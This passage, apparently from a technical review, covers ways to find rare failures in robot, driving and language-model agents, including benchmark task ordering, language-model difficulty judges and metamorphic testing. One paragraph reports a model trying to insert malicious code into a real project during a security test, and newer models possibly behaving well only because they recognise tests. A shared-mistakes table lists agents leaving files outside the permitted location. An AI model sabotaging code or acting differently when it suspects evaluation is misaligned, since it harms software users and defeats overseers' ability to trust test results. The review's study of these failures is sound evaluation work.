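The researchers checked the predictions with more than 500 real attempts, covering twelve changes and two control networks. The predicted and actual rankings of the changes had a correlation of 0.8 for the first network and 0.7 for the second, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the first network and 19 for the second. Some of that error comes from measuring the actual rates with few attempts, since a success rate measured in 20 attempts has a standard error of up to 11 points.

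Some results would have been hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one network's success rate from about 65 to 10 percent, while a person standing nearby made hardly any difference. The researchers then collected about 100 new demonstrations under each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted success rates. Training on these multiplied the success rate under those conditions by 2 to 7.

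The method measures how unfamiliar a scene is to the network, which is not quite the same as how dangerous the scene is. It cannot detect a change that the cameras don't show, such as a heavier object. Majumdar and colleagues predict the effect of a broad change rather than ranking individual starting scenes.

Rare failures would also make the threshold hard to set. If the robot normally fails once in 100,000 attempts, only one ordinary scene in 100,000 should exceed the threshold, so the tester would need about 100,000 photographs of ordinary scenes to set it. This is easier than collecting 100,000 complete episodes, but the prediction would depend on the one or two strangest photographs.

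*Foresight* (2026) tests more directly whether failures carry over from one robot controller to another. Its predictor can learn from one controller and then score another, but it scores episodes already in progress, so it cannot choose initial conditions. The results depended on whether the first controller's episodes covered the behaviour and failures of the second. In one task, the robot should pick up a toy lion and then a banana. Some controllers may fail once they miss the lion, while another may pick up the banana and then go back for the lion. A predictor trained only on the controllers that fail may mistake this recovery for a failure. Predictors trained on weaker agents can therefore raise false alarms about a stronger one, as well as miss its new failures.

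### Choosing tasks for language-model agents

The initial condition for a language-model agent is a task. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks, and developers often publish which ones their agents passed. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) uses these published results to compare 15 ways of choosing which tasks to run first, without rerunning any agents. The comparison covers ten benchmarks, with 12 to 101 agents each.

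One of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 tasks in which the agent must fix a reported problem in real software. GPT 5.2 Codex, a programming agent, failed 136 of them. A tester who can run only 100 of the tasks finds 27.4 of those failures on average by choosing at random. The tester finds 53.0 by choosing the tasks that another language model rates most difficult.

The next table shows the share of selected tasks that ended in failure when testers ran a fifth of each benchmark. All figures come from medians across agents. "Near 50%" means testers started with the tasks that about half of the other agents passed, and "judged hardest" means they started with the tasks that a language model rated most difficult on several criteria. The last two columns compare the judge's saving factor with its ceiling, 1/*p*.

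| Benchmark | Random | Near 50% | Longest text | Judged hardest | Judge's saving factor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 27% | 40% | 34% | 53% | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32% | 43% | 40% | 43% | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 52% | 47% | 52% | 70% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 59% | 56% | 70% | 80% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 60% | 46% | 63% | 85% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
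| TerminalBench 2.0 | 62% | 50% | 56% | 83% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 63% | 49% | 85% | 92% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Mini | 72% | 50% | 80% | 100% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 73% | 52% | 87% | 89% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 78% | 44% | 100% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The median failure rates run from 27 to 77 percent, so these failures are common. Even a perfect predictor could find them only 1.3 to 3.7 times as fast as random testing. The judge comes close to that limit on several benchmarks, but this is much easier than finding one failure in 100,000 tasks. When 73 percent of tasks end in failure, a ranking only has to avoid the easy ones. A failure here also means only that the agent didn't complete the task, and most such failures would do little harm.

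### Using the results of other agents

Only the near-50% ordering uses records of how other agents performed. To test it on one agent, Asgari and colleagues calculated the share of all other agents that passed each task, then ran the tasks in order, starting with those whose share was closest to one half. On SWE-bench Verified, this found a median of 39.8 failures in 100 tasks, compared with 27.4 for random testing. But it did worse than random testing on eight of the ten benchmarks. On USACO, for example, it found 28.5 failures in 62 tasks, compared with 37.2 for random testing.

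This ordering is not really a failure predictor. The researchers adapted it from a method for ranking agents with fewer tasks, where a task that everyone passes or everyone fails is useless because it cannot separate good agents from bad ones. Someone looking for failures wants the tasks that everyone fails. Suppose that three tasks have these records:

| Share of other agents that passed | Near-50% ordering | Lowest pass rate first |
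|---|---|---|
| 5% | Joint last | First |
| 50% | First | Second |
| 95% | Joint last | Last |

The near-50% ordering treats the task that nearly every agent failed and the task that nearly every agent passed as equally unpromising.

If a new agent resembles the others, it should fail about half of the tasks that half of them failed. The ordering should then do better than random testing when the overall failure rate is below 50 percent and worse when it is above. As expected, it did better on the two benchmarks with failure rates below 50 percent and worse on the eight with higher rates.

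Those poor results are therefore evidence that agents share failures. If the other agents' records contained no information about the agent under test, it would fail the selected tasks about as often as any others, which is 27 to 77 percent of the time depending on the benchmark. Instead, it failed between 40 and 56 percent of them on every benchmark. The records predicted its failure rate fairly well, but the ordering selected the wrong tasks for finding failures.

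Asgari and colleagues did not test running the tasks with the lowest pass rates first. This comparison needs only the published results they already used, and it would show how much past failures add to a judgement of difficulty. On benchmarks where most agents pass each task, this ordering is nearly the same as running the tasks closest to a 50% pass rate first, because those tasks also have the lowest pass rates. This may partly explain why the near-50% ordering did well on SWE-bench Verified.

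Even that comparison would leave some doubt about new agents. Two entries in a benchmark can use the same language model with different tools, so the records used to predict an agent's failures may include those of very similar agents. The researchers also left out one agent at a time regardless of its age, so newer agents' results helped to predict those of older ones. A stricter test would use only the records of agents released before a certain date to predict the failures of agents released later.

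A list of pass rates also contains little information about rare failures. Most of the software benchmarks have results from 12 or 13 agents. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of failing a task, all 12 will pass it 89 percent of the time, and the task will then look the same on the list as a perfectly safe one. To predict rare failures, a tester would need a model that learns from similar tasks, as the humanoid predictor learned from similar poses.

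### Asking a language model which tasks look hard

The judge does not use past failures at all. Asgari and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, the description of each task and an explanation of how the benchmark decides whether an agent has succeeded. They withheld the solutions, the hidden tests and all agents' results. For programming tasks, the model rated five aspects from 1 to 4:

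- how hard it is to locate the fault
- how large a change the fix needs
- how much reasoning it takes
- how complex the tests are
- how hard the problem is to reproduce

For other tasks, the judge rated how much work it would take to gather information, how complex the actions were, how much planning was required, how hard the result was to check and how easily the execution could go wrong. The researchers put the ratings on a common scale, added them up and ran the tasks with the highest totals first. The order is the same for every agent, so the judge is estimating *g*, and it does this by reading the task, without any episodes to learn from.

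A single overall rating from 1 to 4 found far fewer failures on SWE-bench Verified, 34.0 instead of 53.0. Ties were probably a large part of the problem. With only four possible ratings for 500 tasks, many tasks tied, and the researchers broke ties by the order in which the benchmark lists the tasks. When they spread the selection over different kinds of task within each rating, the same ratings found 46.0 failures. On SWE-Bench Pro, the single rating found slightly more failures than the five combined, 114.5 compared with 109.0.

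A very simple rule, running the tasks with the longest descriptions first, found nearly as many failures as the judge on SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and Online-Mind2Web, and one more on CORE-Bench Hard. The judge had a much larger advantage on SWE-bench Verified, USACO, GAIA and TerminalBench.

A judge might recognise a well-known task and remember how earlier agents did on it. Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini, an older model whose training data ends in October 2023, before several of the benchmarks appeared. Testing guided by its judgements still found more failures than random testing. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although the model's training data could have included older versions of some tasks.

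The judge's advantage nearly disappears when testers count money instead of tasks, because hard tasks cost more to run. The next table gives median costs for a fifth of each of two benchmarks. Rating the tasks adds about $8 for SWE-bench Verified and $6 for SWE-bench Multilingual. The last row assumes the tester uses the ratings for only one agent.

| | Verified, random | Verified, judged hardest | Multilingual, random | Multilingual, judged hardest |
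|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the tasks | $45 | $80 | $37 | $61 |
| Failures found | 27.4 | 53.0 | 19.0 | 26.0 |
| Cost per failure | $1.64 | $1.51 | $1.95 | $2.35 |
| Cost per failure, including judging | $1.64 | $1.66 | $1.95 | $2.59 |

On SWE-bench Verified, finding each failure costs about 8 percent less than with random testing if the cost of judging is excluded, and about the same if it is included. On SWE-bench Multilingual, random testing is cheaper. A tester can reuse the ratings for other agents, which spreads the cost of judging, but the hard tasks still cost as much to run.

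The saving in money is the saving factor times the cost of a random episode, divided by the cost of a guided one. For SWE-bench Verified this is 1.93 × 45/80, or about 1.1. The extra cost of guided episodes would hardly matter with a saving factor in the thousands, but it can cancel a saving factor of two.

Running only the hardest-looking tasks exaggerates the failure rate, as any search for failures does. Weighting cannot correct this, because the other 400 tasks in SWE-bench Verified could not have been selected. The best method for measuring the rate divided the tasks into groups by features such as the software project and the length of the description, then took tasks from each group in turn. For GPT 5.2 Codex, this method estimated the failure rate to within 0.8 percentage points of the true rate and reduced the cost from $225 to $47.

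### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The value of another agent's failures depends on how far they overlap with those of the agent under test. Suppose that agent A failed 200 of 10,000 tasks and agent B would fail 100 of them. If their failures are unrelated, B will fail about 2 of the 200 tasks that A failed, the same as in 200 random tasks. If it fails 40 of them, running B on A's failures has a precision of 20 percent instead of 1 percent, for a saving factor of 20. In general, the saving factor is

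P(B fails, given that A failed) / P(B fails).

In this example, 60 of B's 100 failures are outside A's record, so the tester would also have to look elsewhere to find all of B's weaknesses.

Agents may make the same kind of mistake even when they have never attempted the same tasks. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for shared mistakes among 22 agents. These agents combined 15 language models with seven *harnesses*, the programs that manage what a model sees and when it stops. The researchers began with 14 tasks from ten benchmarks, generated 347 variations and collected 1,244 failures. They used a language model to explain each failure and to help group failures with the same cause.

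Some of the groups include models from competing developers:

| Mistake | Failures in the group | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves files outside the permitted location | 11 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4-nano |
| Keeps planning a necessary step and never takes it | 5 | GPT-5.4-nano, GLM-5, GLM-5.2 |
| Keeps researching and never creates the required file | 4 | Grok 4.5, Qwen3.8-Max |

The researchers also tested whether a mistake would recur under similar conditions. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but stopped without saving its report, they might ask the same agent to search a database and save the result in another format. They built at least three of these *sibling tasks* before judging the cause. They attributed the mistake to the agent's general behaviour if it recurred in at least two thirds of the sibling tasks, and to the original task if it never recurred.

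Someone testing a new agent could write new tasks with the feature that seems to have caused earlier agents to fail, such as having to save a report after a long calculation, instead of rerunning the exact tasks those agents failed. But Huang and colleagues ran each set of sibling tasks on the agent that had made the original mistake, so they did not measure how often a different agent would repeat it.

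The examples show that models from different developers can share a mistake, but not that they do so more often than expected by chance, and using the formula above requires that comparison. The 1,244 failures produced 536 descriptions, about 2.3 failures per description, so many mistakes may be peculiar to one agent or one task. The researchers also started with tasks that each agent had already failed, which made failures common from the outset.

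### When a newer model fails less often

A newer model that fails less often is not always safer. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation with seven models, and all except Claude Opus 5.5 continued the attack in at least some runs. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had improved or only become better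 at recognising tests. A predictor trained on such results could learn to rate a scenario as safe because the models recognised it as a test.

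## Do agents fail mainly on hard cases, so that a simple rule would do?

A tester who knows the task can often identify the hard cases without training a predictor. For example, a pole that starts out falling quickly is harder to balance than one at rest. If agents fail mainly on such cases, the tester can quickly write a rule to find them, and a predictor is worth building only if it finds failures faster than the rule does. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tried such a rule on four agents and found the first failure about 2 to 8 times sooner than with random testing. But agents also fail on some cases that are easier than ones they pass, and a rule based on difficulty is not designed to find those.

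### Testing the hard end first

Their method, *Prior Random Testing*, needs only the range of each number in the initial condition and the value in that range that makes the task hardest. It works as follows:

1. Choose the first test at random.
2. For each number, find the value that lies farthest from all the values tested so far.
3. Take the number for which this distance is largest relative to its range, and give the new test a value at or near that point.
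4. Keep only the earlier tests with similar values of that number, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining numbers.

Suppose the initial condition is a number between 0 and 1, and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The value farthest from its nearest earlier test is 1, at a distance of 0.3, so the tester tries 1 next and then 0.5. This rule tests the ends of the range early because they have earlier tests on only one side, which suits tasks that are hardest at the extremes. If the middle is hardest, the tester reverses each half of the range, so that tests meant for the ends land in the middle.

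The choice of tests doesn't depend on how the agent performs, so the tester could write the whole list before running the agent once.

Lin and colleagues wanted agents that failed rarely, so for each of four simulated tasks, they trained agents until one failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
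| Task | Balance a pole on a cart | Land on a pad | Drive out of a valley in 200 steps | Walk for 1,000 steps |
| Numbers in the initial condition | 4 | 2 | 2 | 47 |
| Values named as hardest | Both ends of each range | Both ends of each range | Valley floor, no speed | Both ends of each range |
| Failures in 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |

They compared the rule with random testing and four published methods. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz alter earlier test cases, guided partly by how little reward the agent earned. QD also looks for low rewards but tries to cover many kinds of behaviour. G-Model trains a generative model to propose test cases. The table gives the average number of tests needed to find the first failure, over 20 searches.

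| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | Over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Saving factor of Prior Random Testing | 7.8 | 7.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

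The humanoid result is the least certain. Random testing took an average of 1,261 tests to find a failure in these 20 searches, but the overall rate of 112 failures in 100,000 tests is one per 893 tests. Compared with 893, the rule reduced testing by 41 percent, not 58 percent. Its lead over CureFuzz and QD on the humanoid could also be due to chance.

In Mountain Car, MDPFuzz needed less than a quarter as many tests as the rule. The car failed mostly when it started partway up the right-hand slope, whereas the researchers had named the valley floor the hardest place. Starting points near the failures also earned low rewards, which led MDPFuzz towards the failures. Rewards help less in Cart Pole, where every successful episode earns exactly 500, and MDPFuzz took nearly five times as many tests there as random testing.

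The average of 96 tests cannot include the 2,000 passing runs that MDPFuzz received before it started. At this agent's failure rate, a tester has a 67 percent chance of seeing a failure in 2,000 random runs. MDPFuzz is therefore the better choice in Mountain Car only for a tester who already has the passing runs.

### What even spacing can contribute

Prior Random Testing combines two ideas, testing the hard end first and spreading tests evenly. The second comes from *Adaptive Random Testing*, in which Chen, Leung and Mak (2004) tested 12 small numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors. For each test, they drew ten random candidates and ran the one farthest from all earlier tests. This method, called adaptive random testing, reduced the number of tests needed to find the first failure by 1 to 52 percent.

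Spacing tests out can reduce the number needed to find a failure by at most about half. Suppose all the failures lie in one stretch that covers a thousandth of the range. Random testing needs 1,000 tests on average to hit it. A tester who knows the stretch's width but not its location can place 1,000 tests at equal distances, so that exactly one hits the stretch. Whatever order the tester runs them in, it takes about 500 tests on average to reach that one. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009), a later review with the same title, reports a proof that no strategy can do better without information about where the failures are.

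Even that gain may not hold in practice. Arcuri and Briand (2011) object in *Adaptive random testing* that the evidence for it came from simulations or from programs with unreasonably high failure rates.

The rule reduced testing by 80 to 87 percent on three of the four agents, so most of its advantage there must come from testing in the right places. On the humanoid, its gain was close to what ideal spacing could provide. The rule also gives much less guidance on the humanoid, because the starting pose is set by 47 numbers. Putting each number at one end of its range or the other gives about 140 trillion extreme poses, and the rule ranks them all equally.

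### Would a predictor have done better?

Lin and colleagues did not compare their rule with a predictor trained on earlier checkpoints. They mention Indago only as a method that needs training data.

The closest comparison is with the driving agents from 2018. The median one was about as reliable as these four agents, and its predictor had a saving factor of about 200, while the rule's largest saving factor was 7.8. But the tasks differ, and Uesato and colleagues compared their predictor only with random testing and replay. Running the tracks with the sharpest turns first might have achieved much of that saving.

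A predictor would have saved little or no time in finding failures of any of the four agents that Lin and colleagues tested. Random testing found a failure within 16 seconds on average for three of them and within seven minutes for the humanoid. Training a predictor takes minutes at least, whereas a simple rule needs no training.

A learned predictor has an advantage over a simple rule when the tester is slightly wrong about which cases are hard, as happened in Mountain Car. If earlier checkpoints of that agent also failed on the right-hand slope, those failures would have been in their log.

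### Blocks and points

Lin and colleagues then looked at where failures occur. They trained agents with eight learning algorithms on the three smaller tasks, ran up to 100,000 tests on each agent, and found two patterns. *Block-shaped* failures fill a connected region, so the neighbours of a failing condition usually fail too. *Point-shaped* failures are isolated and surrounded by passing conditions.

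The blocks mostly lay where the researchers had expected the task to be hard, while the points lay elsewhere. The blocks appeared in similar places whichever algorithm had trained the agent, which is further evidence that different agents can share *g*, the part of the risk that depends only on the initial condition. The researchers could not map the humanoid's failures, because 100,000 tests are far too few to show shapes in 47 dimensions.

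The difference between the two patterns matters a lot for a predictor. Suppose the initial condition is a single number between 0 and 100, such as a starting speed. A weaker agent fails on 4 percent of the range, and the final agent fails on 1 percent, all of it within that 4 percent. The tester has a log of 1,000 episodes from the weaker agent.

| | Block | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weaker agent fails | From 88 to 92 | 4,000 scattered slivers, each 0.001 wide |
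| Where the final agent fails | From 89.5 to 90.5 | 1,000 of the same slivers |
| Failures in the log | About 40 | About 40 |
| Chance that the nearest logged neighbour of a failure also failed | Nearly 100% | About 4% |
| Random episodes per failure | 100 | 100 |
| Guided episodes per failure | About 4 | About 100 |

With the block, the predictor scores everything between 88 and 92 high, and the final agent fails on a quarter of that stretch. With the points, logged episodes are about 0.1 apart, a hundred times the width of a sliver. Each logged failure has neighbours that passed, so a predictor that relies on similarity learns only that the failure rate is about 4 percent everywhere. Its scores are then correct on average but useless for choosing tests. Replaying the 40 logged failures would still work in this example, since the final agent fails on a quarter of them.

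Even spacing doesn't help with isolated points either, because a pass at one value says nothing about the value next to it.

Whether failures look isolated can depend on how the tester describes the conditions. Suppose a parking agent fails in spaces 3, 8 and 17, which are all next to a pillar. The failures seem unrelated if the predictor receives only the space number, but they form a block if it also receives the distance to the nearest pillar.

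### Failures on easier cases

Agents sometimes fail a case that is easier than one they have passed, so a tester cannot run just the hardest cases and skip the rest. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) uses such failures to identify crashes that the agent could have avoided. In one of its tasks, an agent drives along a two-lane highway and has to avoid other cars. Removing a car ahead makes the case easier, because any series of moves that avoided a crash before would still avoid one. If the agent passes with the extra car but crashes without it, the crash was avoidable and the agent is at fault.

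The researchers took cases in which the agent crashed and made up to 500 harder versions of each by adding a car at a safe distance. They fixed the simulator's random numbers so that chance could not explain a difference. For this task, they could also calculate exactly which crashes were avoidable. Each round of testing had an average of 79.8 avoidable crashes, and the agent passed at least one harder version of 71.2 of them, or 89 percent. The researchers also found cases where the agent failed but passed a harder version in two other tasks, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs over rough ground.

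The agent may still crash more often in harder cases overall, such as heavy traffic, despite the 89 percent figure. A case counts toward that figure if the agent passes just one of 500 harder versions, and an extra car may cause the agent to change lanes earlier and miss the crash by luck.

Engineers call this approach *metamorphic testing*. It compares the outcomes of related cases when nobody knows the right outcome for each case. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) constructs the easier and harder versions automatically, and *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing learned agents, supports metamorphic tests.

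*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often eight openly available driving systems fail on easier cases. Four of the systems combine separate programs for tasks such as perception and planning. The other four are *end-to-end*, which means they rely on a learned model for the whole task.

In each test, the car has to merge, change lanes or cross a junction while another vehicle with priority approaches at the speed limit and a third is stopped farther along the route. The test is easier when either vehicle starts farther away, because any manoeuvre that was safe at the shorter distance is still safe. The researchers calculated roughly how close the two vehicles can be to the car before going ahead becomes impossible, then tested many distances around and beyond that limit.

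Most failures were close to the limit, where the car went ahead even though it had too little time or space. But five of the eight systems also failed on cases that were easier than ones they had passed. The table shows both kinds of failure as a share of all tests.

| System | Type | Manoeuvre | Failures near the limit | Failures on easier cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Separate programs | Lane change | 29.4% | 3.9% |
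| InterFuser | End-to-end | Merge | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | Lane change | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| MILE | End-to-end | Junction with traffic lights | 16.0% | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | Merge | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | Merge | 2.5% | 4.9% |

These are 6 of the 32 combinations of system and manoeuvre. In the other 26, the researchers report no failures on easier cases, although some systems failed whatever the distances. A rule that tested only near the limit would therefore have found most of the failures, but it would have missed two thirds of LMDrive's failures when merging. All four end-to-end systems failed on easier cases, compared with one of the other four, so difficulty may be a worse guide for agents that learn the whole task, but eight systems are too few to be sure. The percentages depend on which distances the researchers chose, so they do not show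 how often these failures would happen in traffic.

Test cases can also be made so hard that they become impossible to pass. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 simulated accidents from one automated search, in which other vehicles were to blame for 151. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by checking that an agent could pass even the hardest starting conditions in their ranges.

### What a search for high risk leaves out

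A learned predictor is less limited than a rule about difficulty, because it can give a high score to a group of easy-looking cases if weaker agents often failed on them. The search may still never run those cases. Suppose the final agent fails on 10 percent of gentle turns in the rain and 20 percent of sharp turns, and each group makes up 1 percent of all conditions. Nearly every pool of 1,000 candidates contains a sharp turn, so pool ranking runs a sharp turn almost every time, even if the predictor gets both failure rates right. The tester may never find out that the agent also fails on gentle turns in the rain.

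G-Model tends to concentrate on the ends of each range, but in Lin and colleagues' experiments the Mountain Car agent failed closer to the middle. In 19 of 20 searches, G-Model ran 100,000 tests without finding a failure, while random testing needed about 2,200 to find one. In Cart Pole, QD concentrated on failures it had already found and missed another group at the edge of the range.

### Dividing the test budget

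A tester can guard against this by reserving some episodes for conditions chosen without the predictor. Suppose 5 percent of guided episodes end in failure, all on hard cases. The agent also fails on one in 2,000 conditions, which look easy and which the guided search never selects. The tester can run 10,000 episodes.

| Share reserved | Expected failures in guided runs | Chance of finding an easy-looking failure, random reserve | Same chance, evenly spaced reserve |
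|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 450 | 39% | 50% |
| 20% | 400 | 63% | 100% |
| 50% | 250 | 92% | 100% |

With a reserve of 20 percent, the tester expects to find 400 failures on hard cases instead of 500, and many of the missing 100 would probably have been similar to each other. If the tester mixes the two kinds of run, the first failure takes 25 episodes on average instead of 20. But the tester also has a good chance of finding a weakness that the guided search would never reveal.

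The last column shows the best case for even spacing, in which the initial condition is a single number and the easy-looking failures form one block. If those failures are isolated points, even spacing does no better than random draws. Random draws also let the tester estimate the failure rate without weighting.

Reserving some episodes for random runs helps much less on a small budget. With 100 episodes, reserving 20 gives only a 1 percent chance of finding the easy-looking failure, and it raises the chance that the guided runs find nothing from 0.6 to 1.7 percent. Even a reserve of 2,000 random runs would have less than a 2 percent chance of finding an easy-looking failure if such failures were as rare as the 2018 humanoid's falls.

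The tester could instead use some of the reserve on easier versions of cases that the agent has just passed. Eniser and colleagues found many additional failures this way in all three of their tasks. Because the agent passed the harder version, developers already know that each of these failures was avoidable. This works only where the tester can tell which changes make a case easier, such as removing a car or smoothing the ground.
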